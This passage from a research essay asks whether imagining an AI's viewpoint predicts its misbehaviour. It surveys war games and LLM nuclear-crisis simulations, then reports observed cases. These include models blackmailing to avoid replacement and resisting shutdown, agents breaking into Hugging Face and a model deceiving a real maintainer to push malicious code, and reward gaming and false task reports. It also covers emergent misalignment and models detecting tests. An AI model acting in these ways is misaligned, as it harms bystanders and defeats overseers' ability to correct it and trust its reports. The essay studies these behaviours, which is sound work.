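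The analysts had thought of the threat and recommended watching for it, but they misjudged its probability. Sherman Kent, whose office produced the estimate, defended it in an article two years later. He argued that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had misjudged how the United States would react, and that no method can tell analysts exactly when an enemy is about to make a dramatic mistake. Khrushchev did have to remove the missiles, but policymakers needed to know what he would do, and imagining what a wise leader would do in his place was a good guide only if he was wise himself.

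The CIA's director, John McCone, also reasoned from the Soviet side and came to the opposite conclusion. The Soviet Union was installing anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba, and he inferred that it wanted to protect something valuable from American planes. His argument and the analysts' both sounded sensible, and it took photographs to settle which was right.

India's nuclear tests of May 1998 also surprised US intelligence. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which had led a new government since March, had promised in its manifesto to exercise the option to acquire nuclear weapons. Retired Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, said that officials and analysts had assumed the BJP "would behave as we behave". Many in Washington thought a test would bring India little in return for the sanctions that would follow, but the BJP and voters who wanted India to be a nuclear power saw more to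 gain.

Mirror imaging was only part of the failure. India had learned to hide its preparations after American diplomats confronted it in 1995 with evidence of an earlier plan, and analysts weren't watching the test site closely enough. Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts and having people argue against the prevailing view. Those steps can show an analyst that an assumption is weak, but replacing it requires information about the other side, some of which was available here in a published manifesto.

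### Why famous cases give no hit rate

These games are famous because something striking happened, so the share of them that were right, say three out of four, is not a reliable estimate of how often war games are right. Suppose that armed forces play 1,000 games, that each produces five unusual events, and that 2% of those events later occur. That makes 100 correct predictions out of 5,000. If historians retell ten of the correct predictions and two of the failures, readers will see a success rate of 83%, although only 2% of all the predictions were correct.

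Missing records make the problem worse, because governments keep many games secret and umpires often write down only a summary. Many results also depend on a condition that may never be met. SIGMA's players explored what would happen if the United States bombed North Vietnam. If the president had decided against bombing, nobody could have checked their answer.

Some political scientists now use war games to study how people make decisions in rare or secret situations, such as nuclear crises. Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider argued for this use in the *European Journal of International Relations* in 2022. A researcher can have many groups play the same game, vary one detail at random between groups, and compare what the groups do. This can show, for example, whether players use a new weapon more when they think it is accurate. It can't show how likely the crisis is, and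 the results apply to real leaders only if players decide roughly as leaders would.

### Games about advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a game about competition to build very powerful AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 people. Two teams play governments, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to allocate its research effort, which moves it along a "technology tree" that the designers drew up in advance. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and a facilitator then works out the results.

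The game has no AI player. If a team builds the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll, adjusted for safety work, usually determines whether it is safe. The 43 games therefore show how people expect governments and companies to behave, not what an AI would choose. The rules also already favour some of the outcomes that kept recurring.

| Recurring outcome | What the game supplied | What the players did |
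| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments respond too late | Companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early | Government teams mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared |
| Teams steal AI secrets | Teams have a "cyber power" score, and a high one can help them win | They used hacking more readily than military force |
| Agreements to slow down break | The facilitator may secretly ask each team whether it will cheat | At least one team usually cheated |
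| China's government and company act as one | Each is a separate team | Players sat together and planned jointly without instructions to do so |
| Nobody delays releasing the most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns | Releasing it can win the game, but the facilitator nearly always offers a delay | No team accepted the delay |

The last outcome is the most surprising, because many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to. It suggests people who care about safety can still behave recklessly when they play a company in a race. But they may have been acting out their idea of a reckless company, and they knew the game was nearly over and nobody would get hurt. Earlier in the game, before the most advanced AI was within reach, some teams agreed to pause.

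The same doubt applies to the finding that players in Chinese roles were often more careful about AI safety than those playing American companies. Most players were from Europe and North America. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. The three facilitators had also designed the game, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions.

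The game's designers haven't formally scored its predictions, but they have reviewed its technology tree. They had made AI progress in the game faster than they expected, to give players a more striking experience, and found that the exaggerated pace was closer to reality than their own expectations. They also admit that the game concentrates on big companies and gives start-ups only a minor part, although start-ups were leading the development of the most innovative AI. The designers chose both the pace and the focus on big companies, so neither shows whether the players foresaw anything. To test the players, someone would have to turn outcomes such as "a government steals a leading model" into dated predictions before the event.

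Government exercises on AI often leave out the AI player too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions with senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. The designers write the attack into the scenario beforehand. This is a sensible way to find out whether ministries know whom to call, but however harrowing the exercise is, it isn't evidence that such an attack will happen.

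The exercises associated with *AI 2027*, such as the one Adler played in, do have a player who acts as the AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues drew on more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people when they wrote that scenario. In recent sessions run by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, the AI player has chosen goals at random, as Adler did by rolling dice.

The setting the organisers choose can largely decide who wins a war game. In one session, the US government was unusually worried about AI and led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the worried government, but it had little to offer an American government and company that were ahead and unwilling to stop, and the AIs won easily. A count of how often the AIs win would therefore mostly reflect the organisers' choice of settings.

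The players' unexpected choices are more useful. In one exercise, AIs with dangerous goals refused to help build more capable successors because they doubted they could control them. In another, a well-meaning AI kept hiding its abilities, which the other players took as proof that it was hostile. Someone working alone on a list of threats might have assumed that a dangerous AI always wants faster progress, or that an AI that hides its abilities must be dangerous. Researchers can look for both behaviours in real systems, whatever the human players' reasons were.

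### When language models play

Researchers can't have a future AI play the AI in a war game, but they can give present models roles that humans normally play. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise in which human players from NATO countries faced an ordinary commercial AI system that played Russia. The designers gave the system weights for Russian priorities and limits on escalation, and it chose its own moves each turn. Such a system can be a lively opponent, but the weights still reflect other people's judgement of what matters to Russia.

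*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models in a war game about a confrontation between American and Chinese ships near Taiwan. Players advised the US president, first on how to respond and whether to use a new AI-controlled weapon, and then on what to do after the weapon had killed Chinese crew members by mistake. They chose from 21 actions over the two rounds. The models played the same game separately, 80 times each.

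GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, with any differences small enough to be chance. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions, and GPT-4o, the most capable of the three, for 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless the other side fired first, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets.

The models also made more aggressive choices when they first wrote out a discussion among the team members than when they gave the team's decision directly. The imaginary team members hardly ever disagreed. The models were bad at imagining themselves in the place of unusual humans. Their choices showed no statistically significant change when Lamparth and colleagues described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath.

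This experiment comes close to testing whether a human in an AI's place acts as the AI would, but Lamparth and colleagues told the models to simulate a team of humans. Where the models and experts differed, the models may have been imitating people badly, and the comparison doesn't show what they would have done without that instruction.

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had models make decisions as national leaders instead of simulating a team of people. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

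In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the game randomly replaced GPT-5.2's already extreme choice with a worse one.

Human players have usually been more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Pauly studied the records of American crisis games from the Cold War and found that senior players tended to avoid using them. Lamparth and colleagues mention historical research in which replacing human players with computer models made play more "rational" but led to more use of nuclear weapons. But Payne had no human players, so nobody knows how often people would have used the weapons in his game.

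Payne's rules could explain part of the result. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and it gained more the further apart the two actions were. A side that got far enough ahead won outright. Conceding therefore gave the opponent territory, and a model trying to win had little reason to do it. The scoring is a simpler explanation than Payne's suggestions that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they feared for their reputation.

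The rules don't explain the differences between the models as easily, since all three played by the same ones. Payne assigned each action a number, with 125 for nuclear threats and displays, 450 for the use of tactical weapons and 1,000 for all-out war. In a scenario about defending an ally, the highest level reached was 850 when Claude played Gemini, 575 when GPT-5.2 played Claude, and 125 when GPT-5.2 played itself. The game between the two copies of GPT-5.2 ran for 40 turns without either side using a nuclear weapon. Each result comes from a single game, so chance may have had a large effect.

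GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when it had a deadline. In scenarios without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models, mostly by holding back while its opponents escalated. In scenarios with a deadline, it won six out of eight and used nuclear weapons in every game. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not fully explain the change. A person who had watched GPT-5.2 play without a deadline and then tried to play its part with one would probably have been far too gentle.

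Its opponents made this mistake. Shortly before GPT-5.2's two most extreme attacks, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often didn't carry out its threats in full, and both times predicted a less extreme move than the one that followed. GPT-5.2 made an error closer to mirror imaging. When Claude did more than it had announced, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude was bad at controlling its escalation. Payne thinks Claude did this on purpose, and that GPT-5.2, which preferred restraint, couldn't see why anyone would. A language model asked to imagine an AI adversary may therefore project itself onto the adversary, as a human would.

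To test directly how well people can stand in for an AI, researchers would need to give people and models the same AI role, with the same goal, information and possible moves, and compare their choices over many games. They would also need to test several models, with and without a deadline, because Payne's results suggest that an AI's play depends on the model and on whether there is a deadline.

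## What AI systems have done, set against what was imagined

By late 2026, AI systems had misbehaved often enough, in tests and on the real internet, to allow a rough check of earlier predictions. The table shows whether someone described each of seven behaviours in advance and, if so, whether the prediction came from perspective-taking or from an argument about goals.

| Group | Behaviour | Predicted | Kind of reasoning | Observed |
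| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined first | Gaming the measure of success | 1960 | Argument about goals | 1998, and often since |
| Imagined first | Blackmail to avoid replacement | 2022 | Perspective-taking, with the goal fixed in advance | June 2025, in a designed test |
| Imagined first | Deceiving strangers to finish a task | 2022 | Both | July 2026, on the real internet |
| Imagined first | Doing what it says would be harmful | 2013 | Argument about goals | October 2026, in replays of a real incident |
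| Not foreseen | Broad misbehaviour after narrow training | None known | | February 2025 |
| Not foreseen | A false tip to the police | None known | | July 2026 |
| Disputed | Resisting shutdown | 2008 | Argument about goals | 2025, but researchers disagree about the cause |

"None known" means that no clear early prediction has come to light, which is weaker than knowing that nobody made one.

### Predictions that came before the behaviour

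In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might pursue the purpose its makers gave it even when they really wanted something else. He was reasoning about goals and didn't need to imagine being the machine. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for getting closer but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Many similar cases followed. In 2016, a program OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game scored more by hitting the same few targets repeatedly than it would have by finishing the race.

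Wiener's warning is so general that some event was almost bound to confirm it. Cotra's 2022 argument about incentives was more specific. She argued that raters' mistakes would teach models to tell raters what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering, and said it had focused too much on users' short-term feedback.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents mainly seemed to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks because of faults in the test. They had already worked out what to submit, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got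 it. The obvious guess is that they broke in to steal the test's solutions, as a cheating student might, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described the break-in that way.

This finding about motive is tentative, because METR had to rely on the agents' written reasoning and on AI tools that were often unreliable at reading it. If it is right, people could have predicted the target from the general argument that systems will go after whatever scores them, but not by asking "what would I steal if I were cheating?" Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote about the attack in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had written a detailed takeover scenario four years earlier, but that had not prepared her for the attack.

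Blackmail is the strongest example in favor of perspective-taking. When Karnofsky considered the AIs' point of view in the appendix to his 2022 Cold Takes post, he listed blackmail among the ways they might get people to help them. Three years later, Anthropic gave 16 language models the job of handling email for a fictional company. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib 2025) describes the best-known test, in which the model reads that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and plans to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him 96% of the time, and the lowest rate among five leading models from five companies was 79%. None of the models attempted blackmail when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals.

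The argument from goals implies that a system will resist replacement, but not that it will use blackmail. Karnofsky thought of blackmail, but so did the test's designers. They put the affair in the emails, and in some versions added messages showing that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, which left the model with few other options. Salib accepts that many of the models would otherwise have tried persuasion first. The 96% is therefore an estimate of how likely one model is to choose blackmail in one situation, and doesn't show how often a real model would be in that situation.

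The two kinds of reasoning make different predictions in one version of the test. Bostrom's argument implies that an agent should accept a replacement with the same goal, while most people would refuse. Models still misbehaved at high rates when Anthropic told them that the replacement fully shared their goals, so imagining yourself in the model's place gives the better prediction here. But in one run Opus 4 wrote that it couldn't verify Kyle's claim about the new system, and an agent that doubts such a claim has a reason to resist even if it cares only about its goal.

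Another test showed how much behavior depends on the model. Each model had a goal, such as promoting American industry, that conflicted with its company's new direction, and a competitor asked it for confidential plans. Nobody was threatening to replace it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked the plans 4% of the time and GPT-4o 6%, but several other models did so 99% or 100% of the time.

### Foreseen by theorists but not by the testers

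In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 deceived real people during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI was testing the hacking skills of seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

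The model used deception in pursuit of its task, although nobody had told it to. AISI says this kind of deception had until recently been "largely theoretical". The theory was right in this case, but the testers hadn't expected behaviour of this severity, or that a model with internet access would act against real people. They had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

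Whether a behavior counts as foreseen therefore depends on who had to foresee it. The table lists deceiving people to reach a goal as foreseen because writers such as Karnofsky and Cotra had described it. That didn't help the maintainer, because the people who set up the test had not applied the idea to their own plans. Asking "what would I do if I were this model, with this task and this internet connection?" might have led them to do so, but nobody has tested this.

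### Behaviour that nobody seems to have predicted

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported the first demonstration of emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security flaws and not mentioning the flaws. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity.

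Before publishing, Betley and his co-authors gave other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. These researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the mentions of Hitler. This is unusually good evidence of a failure of foresight, because they gave their opinions before they knew which results were real. Judging results from a list was also easier than predicting them unaided.

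Perspective-taking would miss this because a programmer who imagines having to write bad code all day might expect to become careless or cynical, but not to start admiring dictators. Betley and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared if the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. One explanation is that the training strengthened a villainous character the model had learned from human writing. Someone who thought of models as playing characters might have predicted the effect, but researchers seem to have proposed this explanation only after seeing the result.

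On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its job was to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The instructions forbade it to create accounts, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", in Anthropic's words, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model found a tip form on a page about the murder and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't contain one.

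The tip ended up as spam and did little damage, though the police objected that nobody had told them about it for two months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes it alongside cases in which Claude models got around a restriction to reach data, and calls the impact of all of them minimal. The tip is on the scorecard because it served no purpose that anyone would think of when asking what an AI's best plan would be. The model seems to have been doing a made-up exercise on a page where it should not have done one. People had long warned that AI systems might do careless damage, but that warning is too general to count as foreseeing this case, since it would cover almost any accident.

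### What models say and what they do

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI replayed the July incident in a simulation. An agent on a long task regularly writes a summary of its work and then continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer.

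With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of its task. But it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked under conditions in which they said, when asked, that this would cause harm. The gap between answers and behaviour depends partly on the question: when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

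Rob Bensinger argued in *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013) that a system could understand perfectly well what people want and still not act on it, because understanding a wish doesn't make it one's goal. The replays fit this argument, and they give reason for caution about asking an AI instead of imagining oneself in its place. Partners and chatbots gave useful answers in the earlier experiments because the questions were close to what people had to predict. Here, the researchers asked for a moral and factual judgement, which was often correct but was little help in predicting what the model would do several hours into a difficult task. They didn't ask the models to forecast their own behaviour, which might have worked better or worse.

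The attacking models considered the possibility of real harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model, so they didn't all plan like villains. Mythos 5 often decided for poor reasons that the maintainer was fictional. For example, it took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers collected 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that let the model continue.

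They call this motivated reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) uses the same term, and also attributes the behaviour to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. People often deceive themselves this way, but it is hard to do on purpose. Someone who asks "what would I do if I were the AI?" knows that the victim in the story is real and imagines an AI that knows it too. A defender who imagines this will look for concealed hostility in a model's reasoning, and may overlook a bad argument for why nobody will get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, Anthropic's own monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident.

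Except for the attack rates, all of this relies on what the models wrote while working, which may not reflect what caused their behaviour.

### The dispute over shutdown

Omohundro imagined a chess robot that would try to stay on so that it could keep playing. In May 2025, a real AI system seemed to do the same. The research group Palisade gave OpenAI's model o3 maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown despite an instruction to allow it.

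Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, examined the experiment that July. They argued that o3 had been given two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and that it was unclear which mattered more. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority, it complied. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, a June 2026 paper by Vansh Gupta, Peter Nutter and colleagues, cites this reanalysis as an example of a simpler explanation that the original experimenters had not ruled out.

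Palisade's researchers responded to their critics with more than 100,000 further trials on 13 models. They confirmed that clearer instructions changed the models' behaviour, but some models still interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time when explicitly told not to. The title of the resulting paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, shows that the researchers agree with their critics that the unfinished task matters.

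That agreement counts against perspective-taking and somewhat in favour of Omohundro's argument. A person imagining shutdown thinks of death, but a model that resists because it hasn't finished its maths problems is behaving as his argument predicts. If the model has only misread its instructions, its behaviour doesn't support his argument, because a system that stops as soon as someone clarifies the order isn't protecting its goal. Each explanation may be true of some models.

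An experimenter could distinguish between some of these explanations by telling the model that another copy will finish the problems. That would remove almost any reason to resist for a system that is only trying to get the problems finished, but not for one playing a character who is afraid to die.

### The case against reading minds into models

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI argued in 2025 that researchers see human motives in AI systems because they expect to. They compared research on AI scheming with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which trainers reported that chimpanzees were using sign language. Herbert Terrace, one of the ape-language researchers, then studied films of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim was mostly copying his teachers. According to a summary by Gupta and colleagues, Summerfield's group argues that both fields attribute too many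 human traits to their subjects, rely on anecdotes, and use words about mental states without justification.

If the critics are right, some entries on the scorecard only resemble the threats people imagined. Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence about what a model does, how that affects people, and why the model does it. They argue that calling a behavior "deception" makes a claim about why the model does it, while most experiments only support claims about what it does. They also found faults in the tests. In a well-known set of 150 scenarios for measuring deception, 27 had at least one version that left out the fact the model was supposed to lie about. They also found that two tools that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity flagged 87% to 100% of answers in some harmless categories, such as sarcasm.

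Researchers who study emergent misalignment usually have a second language model score a model's answers, then count those below some threshold as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers in several ways, changing which model acted as judge and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted. The share of answers counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

They also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular tastes in art and design, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet-themed text, 4.52% did. So if a study finds 6% after training on insecure code, the cause may be that the data is odd rather than that it is harmful. Betley and colleagues originally found about 20% for GPT-4o on their main questions, well above both figures, though that was a different model.

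Domingues and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Position*, then built a larger test. They trained eight models on 13 sets of harmful or unusual data, and for 12 of these sets they trained a second copy of each model on the same questions with good answers. They measured the change in each of eight bad behaviours as

change = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a behaviour that rises from 20% to 60% of answers scores 0.5. The copies trained on good answers scored close to zero, so ordinary training doesn't produce the effect. This doesn't contradict the figures of about 5%, which came from odd data.

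The models differed greatly, with an average change of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's change may reflect lost ability, since it also got worse at ordinary tasks, and the training method may have had little effect on Qwen because of its unusual design. The original method, training on insecure code, produced almost no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions when averaged over these models, but it did make them more discriminatory.

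Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misalignment in another model but found that the apparent success of one cure depended partly on the length of the training answers. About 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to fix the model and protect it against further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched their lengths, bad training worked on the model again. So emergent misalignment is real, but nobody can yet predict from a description of the training data which models will show it or how strongly.

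Defenders of research on scheming have two further replies. The first, which Gupta and colleagues largely accept, is that human terms help people decide what to look for. The second is that behavioural evidence alone is enough to justify monitoring a model or investigating further, particularly if waiting could be disastrous. The critics object to presenting such evidence as proof of a motive, so their complaint is mostly about explaining behaviour and hardly affects the use of imagination to find threats.

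The other reply is that similar things now happen when nobody has designed a test to provoke them. AISI was testing Mythos 5's hacking skill when the model tried to deceive a stranger. Anthropic had also found four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests of hacking skill, after a setup error connected them to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, so it is again unclear whether they believed their targets were real. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major companies.

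These cases show that misbehaviour also occurs outside contrived stories like the one about Kyle and his affair. But they come from evaluations and internal use, often with safeguards off, and the serious ones seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of model activity, 9.2 million of which showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four, so this one may have missed some too.

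### Tests look for what people have imagined

Four of the seven behaviours in the table count as imagined first, but that fraction would be a poor estimate of coverage even if nobody disputed any of the entries. This is because researchers build tests for behaviours they have thought of, and notice others only by accident or when someone outside complains.

Suppose people have imagined 50 kinds of misbehaviour and failed to imagine another 50, and models are capable of ten from each group. Researchers test for every behaviour on the first list and find all ten. They find only one of the other ten, by accident. People then appear to have imagined ten of the 11 known behaviours in advance, or 91%, when they actually imagined ten of the 20 that models are capable of, or 50%.

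The scorecard is an even poorer guide to precision, because it leaves out the imagined behaviours that never turned up. One example is the sabotage that Karnofsky predicted by imagining himself in the AI's place. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models, working as coding assistants in an AI company, would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed cases, though some models frequently refused to help with the research, which is nearly the opposite of quiet sabotage. Results like this get much less attention than blackmail does. A later model might still behave differently.

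Selection can also work in the other direction if models recognise the test. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 invented situations similar to the July incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's later models in 1% or fewer. The later models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Their low rate may therefore mean that the behaviour has gone, or that it appears only when a model thinks nobody is checking. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret as well, because it wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fake.

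The reasons models gave for stopping also matter for prediction. Most of the later models mainly said that the attack would be harmful or outside their task, but Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. Although GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack in these situations, it might do so in an easier one.

### Models learn from the stories

Language models learn from text that includes decades of fiction about rebellious machines and, more recently, scenarios written by researchers. If a model blackmails an engineer because AIs do so in such stories, the prediction helped cause the blackmail.

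Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested this directly in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained language models from scratch, varying how much of the text described AI systems behaving badly or well, then gave the models short scenarios with a choice of actions. Models trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI chose the bad action noticeably more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%. Later training as a helpful assistant weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and choosing an action in a short scenario is very different from working as an agent for hours.

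Researchers at Anthropic found something similar in January 2025, when they trained a model on invented documents claiming that Claude often games its rewards. The model became more likely to game its own rewards, even though the documents contained no examples of how to do it. Further training of the kind companies normally use removed the most serious behaviour. That May, Anthropic reported that transcripts from its own research on a deceptive AI had accidentally got into the training data of Claude Opus 4. When an early version of the model saw similar prompts, it sometimes acted like the AI in the transcripts.

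These experiments show that stories can change what a model does, but not how much of the scorecard stories explain. Stories can't explain the bicycle program of 1998, which wasn't trained on text. They are also an unlikely explanation for the false police tip, and for the attack on Hugging Face if the agents were mainly trying to find out how a scorer worked. Blackmail is the entry that most resembles a familiar plot, and also the clearest success for perspective-taking. A model that learned blackmail from fiction can do as much damage as one that worked it out alone, so the threat was worth finding either way. But Karnofsky may have guessed correctly only because he had read the same kinds of stories the model was trained on.

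## Checks for a scenario built by imagining

Someone who has imagined what an AI might do can run nine checks on the scenario before deciding how seriously to take it. Each check targets a known error in predicting other minds or in judging how likely a story is. Nobody has tested the nine together, and some are only proposals.

| Check | Error it targets | Has anyone tested it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
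| 1. Write down the AI's assumed goal, knowledge, abilities and constraints | Assumptions that nobody noticed making | No |
| 2. Change each assumption and see whether the plan survives | A plan that depends on one detail | Partly: single details strongly affect what AI agents do |
| 3. Restate the scenario without words for mental states | Projecting human motives | Barely: one small experiment on how to describe an AI |
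| 4. Have several people work alone, then act the scenario out | One person's blind spots | Yes, for human conflicts and software flaws |
| 5. List threats from the system's parts | Missing threats that need no clever plan | In other industries, but for AI only in worked examples |
| 6. Multiply the steps and list the harmless outcomes | Mistaking a vivid story for a likely one | The error is well documented, the cure less so |
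| 7. Name a rival explanation and an observation that would separate the two | Reading a motive into behaviour | In single cases, such as the shutdown dispute |
| 8. Test real models | Expecting a real system to match the imagined one | Yes, by OpenAI on its own releases |
| 9. Record a probability and score it | Overconfidence that nobody discovers | Rarely for AI, though weather forecasters have long done it |

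For example, a company might plan to have an AI agent buy its office supplies. The agent would place orders on a supplier's website and fill in a short report for the office manager. Before the company starts using it, an engineer asks, "What would I do if I were the agent and an order failed?" The engineer imagines telling the manager that the order went through and then quietly trying to fix it, because the company might replace an agent that fails. The scene is easy to picture, and the engineer feels it has a 60% chance of happening in the agent's first month.

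### Writing the scenario down and changing it

The engineer first writes down what the story assumes, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Part | Assumed | Changed to | Does the plan survive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Avoid replacement | Get supplies delivered on time | Perhaps, but asking the manager for help may work better |
| Knowledge | The agent knows that the order failed | It receives an unclear error message | No, though it may still report success by mistake |
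| Abilities | It can reorder elsewhere | It can use only one supplier | Hardly, because the supplies will never arrive |
| Constraints | The manager sees only the agent's report | The supplier also emails the manager | No, because the manager will find out |

The list shows that nobody has told the agent the company might replace it. The engineer took that worry from their own working life. The changes also suggest a simple defence, having the supplier email the manager directly.

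Experiments on real agents show how much a single detail can matter, and how easily a person imagining a scenario could pick the wrong one. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair were the same, except that one added a pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to go unchecked or a conflict between goals. When the task was to use a tool and report the result, the models gave deceptive reports 2% to 24% of the time in the neutral version and 27% to 81% in the other.

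The engineer's story relies on the threat of replacement, which counts as pressure. In these tool tasks, pressure produced less deception than any other condition in seven of the nine models, while incentives produced the most in eight. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7% of tasks with an incentive alone but in only 19.3% with all four conditions combined, largely because it refused many more tasks. Xu and colleagues tested combined conditions on only one model and added them in a fixed order, so other models may react differently. They used a language model as the judge, though it agreed with human judges on 97% of a sample of 100.

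The third check removes words such as "hide" and "afraid". The engineer's scenario becomes: "After the supplier's website returns an error, the agent's report lists the order as placed. Its training may have rewarded reports that looked complete, and it can submit the form without a confirmation number." Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, use a definition of this sort. They count a case as deception when

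Φ(report, goal) > Φ(log, goal)

where Φ is 1 if the task looks successful and 0 if it doesn't. The inequality holds only if the report describes a success and the full record of the agent's actions shows a failure. Two people with the report and the log can usually agree on that, even if they disagree about whether the agent wanted to mislead anyone.

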